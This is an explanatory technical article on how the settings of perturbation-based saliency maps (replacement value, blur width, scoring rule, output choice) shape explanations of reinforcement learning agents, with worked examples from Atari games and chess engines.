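# Setting the parameters of perturbation-based saliency maps for reinforcement learning agents

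## What a perturbation-based saliency map measures

A saliency map scores each part of an input by how much it mattered to a model's output. Laid over a photograph or video frame, it usually appears as a tint that is strongest where the score is highest. Perturbation-based methods compute the scores by hiding or altering part of the input, running the model again and measuring how much the output changes. Gradient methods, the main alternative, calculate how the output responds to a very small change in each pixel. Perturbation-based methods need only the model's inputs and outputs, so researchers can apply them to models whose internals they cannot inspect. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) calls such methods model-agnostic.

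The scores also depend on the method's hyperparameters, which the researcher sets, such as how large a region to hide and what to replace it with. Choosing them is harder for a reinforcement learning agent than for an image classifier, which has one obvious output to measure, the probability of a label. An agent's outputs combine estimates of how good the current situation is with estimates of what each action would add, and each decision is part of a longer sequence.

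### The agent and its outputs

A reinforcement learning agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, and learns from rewards, such as points. At each step it receives a state (here, a picture of the game), chooses an action, and then receives a reward and a new state. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. A policy can assign each state either a single action or a probability for every action. The return is the total reward from a given step onwards, usually with later rewards discounted.

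Two kinds of estimate describe how well the agent can expect to do. The state value, V(s), is the expected return from state s if the agent follows its policy. The action value or Q-value, Q(s, a), is the expected return if the agent takes action a now and follows its policy afterwards. The difference between them is the advantage of the action, which Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write as:

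A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Value-based agents estimate Q-values with a neural network and take the action with the highest Q-value. The standard example is the deep Q-network (DQN). Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained it on seven Atari 2600 games, and their input format is still the usual one. They converted each 210 by 160 colour frame to grey, shrank it to 110 by 84 pixels and cropped it to an 84 by 84 square around the playing area. The network received a stack of the last four frames (28,224 numbers) and returned one Q-value for each available action, of which there were 4 to 18 depending on the game. The stack provides information about movement, since a single frame does not reveal velocity (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

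Other agents output a policy directly. An actor-critic agent has an actor, which gives the probability of each action, and a critic, which estimates the state value. The actor's last layer produces a number for each action, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2017) made separate saliency maps for the actor and the critic. It computed the actor's maps from the logits, which gave sharper maps than the probabilities did.

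A DQN's Q-value combines the value of the state with the advantage of the action, so a high Q-value may mean that the action is a good one, or only that the agent is in a good position whatever it does next. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) introduced a network with separate streams for state value and advantage, and its saliency maps of the driving game Enduro show how much the two can differ. The value map marked the score and the road, especially the horizon where new cars appear. The advantage map marked very little when the road ahead was clear, but responded strongly when a car was immediately in front. These were gradient maps, but the difference comes from the outputs themselves, so it matters for perturbation-based maps too.

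Reading the advantage from an ordinary DQN takes one adjustment. If an agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value, its state value equals that Q-value. The advantage of its chosen action is then zero by definition, and it stays at zero under any perturbation that leaves the choice unchanged. Wang and colleagues centred the advantages on their mean over all actions instead, accepting a constant offset from the textbook definition. Huber, Limmer and André (2022), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, follow them and subtract the mean Q-value:

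A(I, a) = q(I, a) − mean of q(I, a′) over all actions a′

Here I is the input image and q the network's estimate. "Advantage" has this sense from here on.

### The recipe and its settings

Huber and colleagues describe a procedure common to the five perturbation-based methods they compared. It has five steps:

1. Perturb: hide or alter one region of the input and leave the rest as it was.
2. Query: run the agent on the altered input.
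3. Compare the new output with the output for the original input.
4. Score: turn the comparison into a number and assign it to the pixels in the region.
5. Repeat with other regions until every pixel has a score.

Methods that perturb at random may run all their queries before computing any scores, but they use the same components. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) found 26 published explanation methods that work by removing features, and showed that three choices define each one: how it removes a feature, which behaviour of the model it examines, and how it summarises the effect. The choices are independent, and Covert and colleagues recombined them to produce more than 60 further methods.

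Removing a pixel means replacing its value with another one, because the network takes an input of fixed size. For an agent that plays from images, the three choices break down into six settings.

- The region has a shape, a size and a stride, which is the distance between one position and the next. Small regions give finer maps at a higher price. Covering an 84 by 84 frame takes 441 queries with adjoining 4 by 4 patches and 7,056 with single pixels.
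- The replacement value can be black, grey, a blurred copy of the original, noise or a plausible alternative. None of these is neutral. A grey square brings in edges that were not in the picture, as Greydanus and colleagues point out, and a blur leaves some of the original information behind.
- The perturbation can affect one frame or several. Greydanus and colleagues altered only the current frame, since their agents carried earlier frames in an internal memory. In the notation of Huber and colleagues a pixel has four channels, one per frame, so hiding the pixel hides it in all four. A ball missing from the newest frame alone has apparently just vanished, whereas a ball missing from the whole stack was never there.
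- The output can be a logit, a probability, a Q-value, a state value or an advantage.
- The scoring rule converts the change in output into a saliency score. It may keep the sign of the change, discard it or square the change, and it may take in one action or all of them.
- The number of samples matters for methods that choose regions at random. Too few samples leave noise in the map.

What a saliency map measures depends on which network output it is computed from. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) distinguishes between an agent's behaviour (how it acts), the outcomes of that behaviour (the return it collects) and its predictions of those outcomes. A map of the logits concerns behaviour. A map of the state value concerns a prediction, and it can mark a region that has no influence on what the agent does.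 *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) makes this point for Shapley values, which divide credit among features by averaging their effects over many combinations. Applied to a value function, Shapley values explain the function as a predictor and bear no relation to the agent's behaviour or performance. Applied to a policy, they explain its decisions but not how well those decisions turn out. The usual perturbation method cannot measure outcomes, because it runs the network on one altered input and does not continue the game from there.

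### Occlusion, RISE and LIME

Work on agents repeatedly uses three general methods, occlusion, RISE and LIME. Researchers designed occlusion and RISE for image classifiers, and LIME for any classifier, including text classifiers. To apply these methods to a DQN, researchers replace the class probability with a Q-value, usually that of the action the agent would choose.

Sliding-patch occlusion is the oldest and simplest. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square across a photograph and plotted the probability of the correct label for each position of the square. They wanted to know whether the classifier located the object or relied on its surroundings. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the most probable label became "tennis ball".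 For a Q-value, with I′ as the input after the patch has covered pixel λ, the score is:

S(λ) = q(I) − q(I′)

A positive score means that covering the pixel lowered the Q-value. Huber and colleagues compute 1 − q(I′), which shifts every score by the same amount and gives the same map after normalisation. The settings are patch size, stride and colour. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) ran the method on 224 by 224 photographs with a 64 by 64 window and a stride of 8. If the window stays inside the image, it has 441 positions, each covering about 8% of the image.

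The method that Petsiuk and colleagues themselves proposed, RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation), hides many places at once. It multiplies the image by a random mask that keeps some areas and darkens others to black, and it does so thousands of times. The importance of a pixel is the expected output over those masks that leave the pixel visible. With N masks M₁ to M_N, and p the probability that a mask keeps a given cell, the estimate is:

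S(λ) = (1 / pN) × Σᵢ q(I ⊙ Mᵢ) × Mᵢ(λ)

Here ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and Mᵢ(λ) is the value of mask Mᵢ at pixel λ. The map is a weighted sum of the masks, and masks that preserve a high output get a high weight.

Petsiuk and colleagues made each mask by drawing a small grid of zeros and ones, enlarging it smoothly to slightly larger than the image, and cropping it at a random offset. They did not mask pixels independently because scattered single-pixel changes can swing a network's output for no meaningful reason, and the number of possible masks would be enormous. Their grid had 7 by 7 cells, each covering 32 by 32 pixels, and they kept each cell with probability 0.5. They empirically chose to use 4,000 masks for one classifier and 8,000 for another. Some maps were still noisy, especially for images with objects of varying sizes.

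RISE doesn't subtract the output for the original image, so adding a constant to every output raises every score by roughly that constant. In principle this preserves the ranking of the scores, but the sampling noise grows in proportion to the constant. This matters little for probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1. Q-values have no such bounds, and an agent in a strong position may assign large ones to every action, so RISE may need more masks for an agent than for a classifier.

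LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) replaces patches and grids with segments that follow the picture. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, divide an image into superpixels, which are connected groups of similar pixels, and grey out random combinations of them. They then fit a simple linear model that predicts the network's output from the list of superpixels still present. Writing z for an altered image and z′ for its list of ones (present) and zeros (absent), the fit looks for the weights w that minimise:

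Σ π(z) × (f(z) − w · z′)², where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here f is the network's output and D measures how far the altured image z is from the original image x. Samples closer to the original count more in the fit, and the width σ controls how quickly their weight falls with distance. Each superpixel's weight in the fitted model is its saliency score. To keep the explanation short, Ribeiro and colleagues first select K superpixels and fit weights only for those. They set K to 10 for their photographs.

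"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, describes two cases where the method must fail. If a model labels sepia-toned pictures as "retro", the presence or absence of superpixels cannot explain the label. If the network responds in a strongly non-linear way even close to the original image, a linear model cannot approximate it accurately.

Methods called LIME can differ in several settings. *GLIME* (2023) describes a regression over all superpixels with a penalty on large weights, instead of selecting K superpixels. According to *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019), a removed segment is filled with either its own mean colour or a colour the user chooses, with grey as the default. This choice may matter little on a photograph, but on an Atari frame, where many objects are a single flat shade, filling a segment with its own mean can leave it unchanged.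 Huber and colleagues set removed superpixels to 0. The number of segments and samples also varies. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) used the original code's defaults of 50 superpixels and 1,000 samples.

### A two-pixel example

A toy agent with two pixels shows how much the replacement value alone can do. Let a and b be brightness values between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and let the Q-value of the agent's chosen action be:

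Q = 2a + 3|b − 0.5|

The Q-value rises with the brightness of a and with the distance of b from mid-grey. If the current frame has a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, then Q = 1.8 + 1.2 = 3.0. Hiding one pixel at a time gives the following results.

| Replacement value | Fall in Q after hiding a | Fall in Q after hiding b | Top-ranked pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 1.8 | −0.3 (Q rises) | a |
| Grey (0.5) | 0.8 | 1.2 | b |
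| Average over all brightness values | 0.8 | 0.45 | a |

When black is the replacement, a scores as far more important than b. When grey is the replacement, b scores higher, even though the agent, frame and scoring rule are the same. Black is close to b's present value of 0.1, so it barely changes b's contribution, and hiding b even raises the Q-value because black is slightly further from mid-grey. Grey is the only value that removes b's whole contribution. Averaging the Q-value over all possible brightness values, another removal technique that Covert and colleagues list, ranks a first again.

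The ranking of the two pixels also depends on the replacement colour under RISE and LIME. RISE, with all four possible masks equally likely, scores pixel a at 3.15 and pixel b at 2.1 when masked pixels turn black, but 2.4 and 2.6 when they turn grey. LIME, fitted with a constant term and no penalty, returns exactly the numbers in the first two rows of the table, because the effects of the two pixels are additive. All three methods agree on the ranking for each replacement, and all three reverse it when the replacement changes. In a real network, where the effect of one region depends on what the others contain, the methods can also disagree with each other.

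The scoring rule makes a smaller difference here. With a score of −0.3, b ranks below a pixel with no effect if the rule keeps the sign, and above it if the rule discards the sign.

The choice of output can remove b from the map altogether. Suppose the agent also has a second action with a Q-value of 1 + 3|b − 0.5|, which is 2.2 in the current frame. Then b adds the same amount to both actions' Q-values, much as a strong position raises the Q-value of every action. The advantage of the chosen action is a − 0.5, which doesn't depend on b. No replacement value can therefore make b salient in an advantage map, although b is the most important pixel in the Q-value map with grey replacement.

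### Three meanings of "reflects the agent's reasoning"

Researchers usually claim that a good saliency map reflects the agent's reasoning. Huber and colleagues, for example, want to verify whether a map "matches the internal reasoning behind a [deep reinforcement learning] agent's action selection". This property is called fidelity or faithfulness, and its definitions vary. Ribeiro and colleagues ask for local fidelity, meaning that the explanation corresponds to how the model behaves near the input. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, requires an explanation to identify all image regions that substantially influence the output and no others. Cheng and colleagues judge an explanation against the agent's true policy or behaviour. These definitions involve at least three distinct claims that need different evidence: output prediction, game relevance and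 mechanism match.

Output prediction is the most modest claim. A map succeeds if altering the regions it ranks highest, using the chosen replacement, changes the chosen output more than altering other regions does. Both maps of the two-pixel agent pass, even though they contradict each other, because each describes the effect of a different intervention. Researchers usually test this claim with further perturbations, for instance by restoring hidden pixels in order of salience and tracking the output (the basis of the insertion score). These tests also require settings, and *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* notes that they are sensitive to the size of the altered regions, the replacement and, for classifiers, the class whose confidence they track. A good result therefore supports the map for the settings used in the test, and how far it carries over to other settings has to be tested.

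A stronger claim is game relevance, that the map marks the features of the game that drive what the agent does. Suppose that pixel b belongs to a flashing object and only ever takes the values 0.1 and 0.9. Both are 0.4 away from mid-grey, so b always adds 1.2 to the Q-value, and its flashing changes nothing during play. A map made with grey replacement still ranks b first, because it sets b to a brightness that the game never produces. The altered image is a simple example of an out-of-distribution input, one unlike anything the agent met in training. Evidence for game relevance has to come from making changes that can occur in the game, such as moving a ball or removing an opponent, and checking whether the agent then acts differently.

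Human judgement is a poor substitute for such evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues describe a classifier that recognises a car partly by the road beneath it. A map that marks the road correctly shows what the classifier uses, but it scores lower when compared with a box a person has drawn around the car. The same could easily happen with a game-playing agent that relies on a cue no human player would use.

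The most demanding claim is mechanism match, that the map corresponds to variables the network computes internally. Inputs and outputs alone cannot establish it. The term |b − 0.5| could come from one hidden unit that measures b's distance from mid-grey, or from the sum of two units, one active when b is brighter than mid-grey and the other when it is darker. Both networks return the same Q-value for every input, so any given settings produce identical perturbation-based maps for the two.

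Zeiler and Fergus found a related gap in a real classifier. They compared their occlusion maps with the feature map that responded most strongly in the network's top convolutional layer, a late stage of its image processing. In one photograph, that feature map responded to people's faces, while the predicted label depended on a dog. In another, it responded to the lettering on a car, while the label depended most on a wheel. The classifier combines many feature maps, so the strongest internal response need not decide the output. Checking a saliency map for mechanism match therefore requires a reference mechanism, a part of the network's computation that researchers have worked out by other means.

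## Blur-based maps of Atari agents

Greydanus and colleagues wanted saliency videos that covered whole games. They found the existing gradient maps hard to read, so they developed a method that blurs one small part of the frame at a time. They chose its settings by looking at the maps it produced. Those settings stayed in use after the study, partly because Greydanus (2017) released the code and the trained agents in *visualize atari*. *Explain Your Move* (2019) used the same blur and agents for its Atari experiments.

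The agents were actor-critic networks, each trained for 40 million frames. They received one grey frame of 80 by 80 pixels at a time, with brightness scaled to between 0 and 1. Four convolutional layers fed into a long short-term memory (LSTM) layer, which carries a vector of numbers from one step to the next. Without a DQN's stack of frames, the agents could detect movement only through this memory.

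### The formula and its settings

Let I be the current frame, A a blurred copy of it, and M a mask with values between 0 and 1 that is highest at the point under test. The altered frame is:

I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

The agent receives the blurred copy where M is close to 1 and the original where M is close to 0. The mask is a two-dimensional Gaussian (a bell curve) with a variance of 25, or a standard deviation of 5 pixels. Its peak has to be about 1, because a Gaussian that sums to 1 would peak at 0.006 and barely change the frame. The blurred copy's share d pixels from the centre is then exp(−d²/50), which is 61% at 5 pixels and 14% at 10.

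Running the agent on I′ gives two scores, one for the policy and one for the state value:

S_π = ½ ‖π_u(I) − π_u(I′)‖²

S_V = ½ (V(I) − V(I′))²

Here π_u is the list of logits. The policy score is half the sum of the squared changes in the logits. Neither score shows whether an output rose or fell, and *Explain Your Move* criticises the policy score for mixing the changes for all actions.

| Setting | Choice | Stated reason |
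|---|---|---|
| Replacement value | Blurred copy of the frame | Brings in little new information |
| Blur width | 3 | None |
| Mask variance | 25 | None |
| Spacing | One point every 5 pixels | Good maps at a lower computing cost |
| Policy output | Logits | Sharper maps than with probabilities |
| Frames altered | Current frame only | The map should show what the agent uses in this frame |
| Scoring rule | Half the squared change | Resembles a gradient in the direction of the blur |

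None of these reasons is based on a measurement of fidelity, but the wider spacing does save computation. With one point every 5 pixels, a map takes 256 queries instead of 6,400, and a video of 2,000 frames takes 512,000 instead of 12.8 million. Greydanus and colleagues called the maps at this spacing "acceptable" in their 2017 workshop version and "good" a year later.

The logits probably gave sharper maps because softmax flattens differences once an agent is nearly certain. Suppose two actions have logits of 8 and 0, so the agent picks the first with a probability of 0.9997. If blurring a region cuts the 8 to 4, the policy score computed from the logits is 8, but the probability only falls to 0.982. However, the logit-based score can also be positive when the policy doesn't change. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so a blur that raises every logit by 1 leaves the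 policy unchanged, but with six actions it still gets a score of 3.

Greydanus and colleagues justify the scoring rule by comparing it with a gradient. They suggest that their maps are easier to interpret because the blur changes the image in a direction a person can understand, whereas an ordinary gradient can point towards an image that makes no visual sense. But estimating a gradient involves dividing the change in output by the size of the change in input, and the policy score omits this step. A region that the blur alters a lot will therefore tend to score higher than one it barely alters, even if the network is equally sensitive to both.

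Greydanus and colleagues published a notebook that compares their maps with gradient maps. The brightness of each overlay depends on a hand-set number called "fudge_factor", which is 200 for the actor's blur map and 100 for the critic's, against 1 and 15 for the gradient maps. A bright blue patch and a faint red one therefore don't show that the region matters more to the actor than to the critic. The notebook also has separate arguments for the radius of the mask and the spacing of the points, both set to 5. When Huber and colleagues restated the method under the name Noise Sensitivity, they described a blurred circle of radius r around every rth pixel, so a single number sets both the radius and the spacing.

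### What the blur removes

How much the blur removes depends on whether the 3 is a variance or a standard deviation. The workshop version calls it a variance, which would make the standard deviation only 1.7 pixels. The later formula has σ = 3 for the blur and σ² = 25 for the mask, which suggests that the 3 is a standard deviation. *Saliency Generation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a re-implementation from xaitk-saliency intended to keep the original parameters, also passes the 3 to a SciPy function that expects a standard deviation, and it gives the mask a standard deviation of 5.

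A Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. For a bright rectangle of w by h pixels on a plain background, the centre keeps this share of its contrast:

erf(w / (2√2 σ)) × erf(h / (2√2 σ))

Each factor is the share of the bell curve that falls inside the object's width or height, and erf is the error function. The formula gives the following results at the mask's peak.

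| Object | Contrast kept if σ = 3 | Contrast kept if σ² = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| One-pixel ball | 1.8% | 5% |
| Bar of 2 by 8 pixels, about the shape of a paddle | 21% | 43% |
| Block of 10 by 10 pixels | 82% | 99% |
| Uniform area | 100% | 100% |

Greydanus and colleagues describe the blur as adding spatial uncertainty, which makes the policy less sure where the ball is. But blurring a one-pixel ball is closer to deleting it. The spacing of the grid points makes little difference, because away from the edge of the frame every pixel is within 2.8 pixels of one, and even at that distance the ball keeps only about 16% of its contrast. The same setting only softens the outline of a large block. Brightness falls by half at a long straight edge and hardly at all in the middle, so a large object that matters to the agent may show up as an outline or not at all.

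Blurring doesn't change a uniform area, so the area gets a score of zero however much the agent depends on it. If an agent fires because the column above its ship is clear, the map can't highlight the clear space itself. In SpaceInvaders, both the actor's and the critic's maps often highlighted the area above the ship, and Greydanus and colleagues suggested that the agent might be checking whether it had cover or a clear shot. The highlighting there must come from something the blur could alter, such as a shield, a shot or the edge of the ship.

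Small objects also look bigger on the map than they are. If the logits change in proportion to the contrast a ball loses, the squared score falls to half its peak about 4 pixels from the ball. A one-pixel ball then produces a spot about 8 pixels across, a tenth of the frame's width.

This matters most when researchers draw conclusions from a missing highlight. Greydanus and colleagues used their maps to diagnose three agents that played badly. In Enduro, the map highlighted the distant mountains but not a car the agent should have avoided. But a nearby car covers more pixels than a distant one, so the blur removes less of it when a collision is close. The diagnosis may still be correct, but a low score for the car is weak evidence for it.

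Their diagnosis of the MsPacman agent has better support. The maps marked the corridors but not the ghosts, so they checked the rewards and found that the agent received zero reward when a ghost caught it. It therefore had little reason to learn to avoid ghosts. This explanation doesn't depend on the blur settings.

### Planted hint pixels

The best evidence for the maps comes from an experiment in which Greydanus and colleagues decided in advance what the agents would rely on. For each of three games (Pong, SpaceInvaders and Breakout), they used a strong agent as an expert. They added a few "hint pixels" to the top of every frame, with one position per action, and lit only the position for the expert's most probable action. They then trained new agents, by supervised learning, to predict the expert's policy from these frames. An agent could do well by using only the hint pixels, and they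 called agents that did this overfit.

Control agents had the same training, except that their hint pixels took random values, so they had to learn from the game itself. Training stopped after 3 million frames, when every agent's average score was at or above the human baseline. Greydanus and colleagues could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play, but the saliency maps clearly differed in all three games, with the hint pixels standing out for the overfit agents.

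This experiment tests fidelity because the training determined what the maps should show before anyone made them. The control agents make the test more convincing because their frames also contained hint pixels, so blurring the top of the frame changed their input too. A method that marked any small bright detail would have marked the hints for both groups.

It is also an easy test. The hint pixels are tiny and away from the gameplay, so the blur removes them almost completely. They strongly affect the overfit agent's output, and because they change with the recommended action, the agent can't reliably recover them from memory. A plain grey patch would probably have found them too. The result therefore doesn't favour a blur width of 3 over any other, or show that the maps rank a ball, a paddle and a wall of bricks correctly.

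As expected, the map of the overfit Breakout agent marked the hints, but in some frames it also marked the ball, and the experiment cannot show whether the agent was using the ball. Pointing the hint at a wrong action during play would have directly measured how far the agent followed it.

Maps made at different stages of training give some further support. Greydanus and colleagues saved copies of their agents every 10 million frames. The maps of early copies had no clear focus, while those of later copies highlighted features such as the ball and paddle in Breakout. So the maps must depend on what the network has learned, although Huber and colleagues later found that maps from this method changed little when they randomised the output layer's weights.

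Greydanus and colleagues also asked whether the maps helped people. They showed 31 students at Oregon State University videos of an overfit agent and a control agent playing Breakout, first without saliency maps and then with them, and asked which agent had the more robust strategy.

| Answer | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Overfit agent | 48.4% | 25.8% |
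| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

For the control agent, the rise is from 11 students to 18 in a group of this size. Students who changed their minds generally said that the other agent was attending to "the green dots". The students also answered a second question, about which piece of visual information each agent mainly used. For the overfit agent, 67.7% named the ball when they had no maps, and the same share named the hint pixels when they had them.

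Every student saw the videos in the same order, and no group watched twice without maps, so some of the change could come from a second viewing. The explanations about green dots make it likely that the maps caused most of it. But the survey measured whether people believed the maps, and a misleading map with the same tint on the hint pixels would have persuaded the students just as well.

### The Pong agent and the ball

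The Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent couldn't return. From watching it play, Greydanus and colleagues thought that it lured the opponent towards the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top, but they changed their minds after seeing the maps. As the ball approached the agent's paddle, the map marked almost nothing except the paddle, leaving even the ball unmarked. After the kill shot, the map marked only the ball.

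They argue that the agent has little need to look at the ball and the opponent because both move deterministically. They conclude that the agent learned a precise series of actions that wins the point, and overfitted to this opponent. In the workshop version, they wrote that the agent "probably" ignored the ball for this reason, but they dropped "probably" in the later version. Determinism can't be the whole explanation, however, because the ball is just as predictable after the kill shot, when the map marks it strongly.

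The blur is strong enough to remove nearly all of a ball, but only from one frame. The notebook runs each altered frame with the memory that the agent stored at the previous step, when the ball was still sharp. An agent that had followed the ball for the past second could infer its current position from that memory, so its logits would hardly change. In that case, a low score means that the current image of the ball adds little to the agent's memory, and the agent may still depend heavily on the ball.

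The two explanations partly overlap. Greydanus and colleagues write that the ball needs little "frame-wise attention", which would also be true of an agent that looks at a predictable ball now and then and remembers it in between. Their further conclusion, that the agent is playing out a fixed series of actions, needs more evidence. But the map marks the paddle, which weakens the memory explanation, because an agent should also be able to remember where its own paddle is.

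Recurrent agents can learn to track a ball they can't see. *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (2015) introduced Flickering Pong, in which each frame has a 50% chance of being hidden. Individual units in the trained agent's LSTM layer responded to events such as the ball bouncing off a paddle, which no single frame can show. But memory only partly makes up for missing frames. In *On Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs* (2018), three recurrent agents averaged between 18.3 and 18.6 points with every frame visible and between 1.6 and 7 with flickering. Losing half of all frames is a much harsher test than losing the ball from one, but these agents had trained with flickering and the Pong agent had not.

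Greydanus and colleagues also examined the agents' LSTM memory. Its values have no spatial layout to blur, so they shrank the whole memory vector by 1% and measured how much the policy changed. In Pong and Breakout, the policy changed most just before the ball reached the paddle. The pattern was less clear in SpaceInvaders.

That is the same phase of play in which the Pong map leaves out the ball, as the memory explanation would predict. But Greydanus and colleagues call the result preliminary and point out that the policy might be most sensitive to any perturbation at that moment. One could check this by making an equally small change to the features extracted from the frame and seeing whether its effect peaks at the same time. Shrinking the memory vector also keeps the proportions between its entries, so it preserves whatever the vector encodes about the ball. This test therefore measures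 sensitivity to the strength of the memory signal and can't show what the agent remembers.

Later work on other Pong agents makes the memory explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) converted recurrent agents into finite-state machines, which have a limited number of states, each with a fixed action, and rules for moving between them. They compressed the network's memory and its image features into discrete codes, recorded which code followed which during play, and merged equivalent states. The resulting machine for one Pong agent had 3 states and 10 kinds of observation, and achieved a perfect score of 21. Each observation led to the same action whatever state the machine was in, so the machine needed no memory.

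Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, found what looks like the opposite. They studied the machines before merging any states. In one Pong machine, they found a single point, reached once per rally, where the next move depended on the screen. A gradient-based map showed that the ball and the tips of the paddles determined which branch the machine took. The branching came from a tiny difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds. When they removed all the branches but one, the machine played a fixed sequence of actions regardless of the screen and still scored 21.

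The two descriptions of Pong play, one without memory and one without observations, can both work because the games were deterministic. If every rally repeats, either the current frame or a count of the steps is enough to work out how far the rally has got and choose the next action. Danesh and colleagues show that the fixed sequence proposed by Greydanus and colleagues is possible, at least for a similar agent. They also show that a ball can be salient without being strategically useful, and warn that human intuition about salient inputs can be "highly misleading".

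A more direct test for the original agent would be to blur the ball in several consecutive frames and let the agent update its memory from the blurred frames. If the agent relies on remembering the ball, its policy should change more as more frames are blurred. If it is playing out a fixed sequence of actions, its policy should hardly change however long the ball stays blurred.

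## Removing chess pieces and scoring one action

A blur can erase one object and barely change another. In chess, a researcher can avoid this problem by removing a single piece and leaving the rest of the board unchanged. The scoring rule is harder to choose. *Explain Your Move* introduced SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), a rule meant to mark only the features that matter to the action the agent chose.

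Most of its chess experiments used Stockfish 10, an engine that searches through future moves and evaluates positions with heuristics. Stockfish is not a reinforcement learning agent, but SARFA needs only a value for each legal move, which serves as the Q-value.

### The queen and the pawn

In the main example, Stockfish plays White and moves a bishop to the square b6 (written Bb6). From there the bishop attacks both Black's queen and one of Black's rooks, and a white knight protects the bishop. A good map of this move should mark the knight, the black queen and the rook.

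Two other pieces are harder to score correctly. White's queen plays no part in the tactic, but removing it lowers the value of every move by roughly the same amount. Removing a black pawn on c6 makes Bb6 look worse relative to the alternatives, but only because another move, Bb4, becomes better (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2020, *Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution (SARFA)*).

The older scoring rules mark pieces like these. Greydanus and colleagues' state-value score marks the white queen because removing it changes the value of the position. A rule from Iyer and colleagues (2018), which measures the drop in the chosen action's Q-value, as occlusion does, also marks the queen. Removing the pawn changes the policy, so a policy map marks the pawn.

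*Explain Your Move* therefore proposes two properties for saliency scores. Specificity means a feature scores highly only if removing it lowers the value of the chosen action more than the values of the others. Relevance means a feature scores low if removing it mainly changes the values of other actions.

### The formula

Let s be the original position, s′ the position after the removal, and â the chosen action. The specificity term first turns the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax, then takes the fall in the chosen action's probability:

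P(s, â) = exp(Q(s, â)) / Σₐ exp(Q(s, a))

Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â)

Δp is zero if every Q-value falls by the same amount, which is how SARFA drops the white queen.

The relevance term leaves out the chosen action and applies a softmax to the rest, which gives a distribution P_rem before and after the removal. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the two distributions differ, and is zero if they are identical:

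D = Σ P_rem(s′, a) × ln(P_rem(s′, a) / P_rem(s, a)), summed over all a ≠ â

K = 1 / (1 + D)

K is 1 when the other actions keep their relative values and approaches 0 as those values shift. The saliency score is the harmonic mean of the two terms, which is low if either term is low:

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

The formula works as intended only when Δp is positive. If removing a piece makes the chosen move more attractive, Δp is negative, and S can be negative, or very large when Δp and K nearly cancel. *Explain Your Move* defines the score as between 0 and 1 but gives no rule for this case. Implementers have to add one, for instance by setting such scores to zero.

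Removing a piece also changes which moves are legal. The removed piece's moves disappear, and pieces that it blocked gain new ones. SARFA compares only the moves that are legal in both positions. Suppose three moves have Q-values of 2, 1 and 0, and the second belongs to the removed piece. If all legal moves were counted, the first move's probability would rise from 0.67 to 0.88 after the removal, even if the other two Q-values stayed the same. Because SARFA leaves the second move out of both calculations, the probability is 0.88 before and after, and Δp is zero.

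Under this restriction, a piece whose only role is to block a strong alternative gets no credit, because the comparison ignores the move that becomes legal when the piece is removed. Removing the piece that makes the chosen move is also a problem, because that move becomes illegal and Δp is undefined. One published map, for a queen sacrifice, highlights the queen that moves, so the implementation must have some rule for this case, but the paper doesn't state it.

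### A worked example

In this example, an agent has three actions, whose Q-values are 2, 1 and 0. It chooses the first, which has a softmax probability of 0.665. The table compares four possible effects of removing a piece. It also gives the score when every Q-value, before and after the removal, is ten times larger.

| Q-values after removal | Fall in chosen Q-value | Fall in advantage | SARFA score | SARFA score, Q-values × 10 |
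|---|---|---|---|---|
| All fall by 1: (1, 0, −1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chosen action falls: (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Second action rises: (2, 3, 0) | 0 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Third action rises: (2, 1, 3) | 0 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.17 |

The first row is the white queen case. SARFA handles it correctly, and so does the advantage, which is a simpler way to get specificity. In the second row, the chosen action's probability falls by 0.243. The other two actions keep their values, so K is 1 and the score is 2 × 0.243 / 1.243, or about 0.39.

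In the last two rows, as in the case of the pawn, only a competing action changes. The relevance term should lower their scores, but at the original scale both score higher than the second row, where the chosen action itself gets worse. The third row is the more serious failure. Its second action was already the best of the rest, so improving it changes the distribution over the rest very little, and K stays high (0.85). K measures whether the other actions change relative to one another, so it can miss a change in their values relative to the chosen action. A chess position usually has many more moves, so the pawn on c6 may still score low in the published example, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

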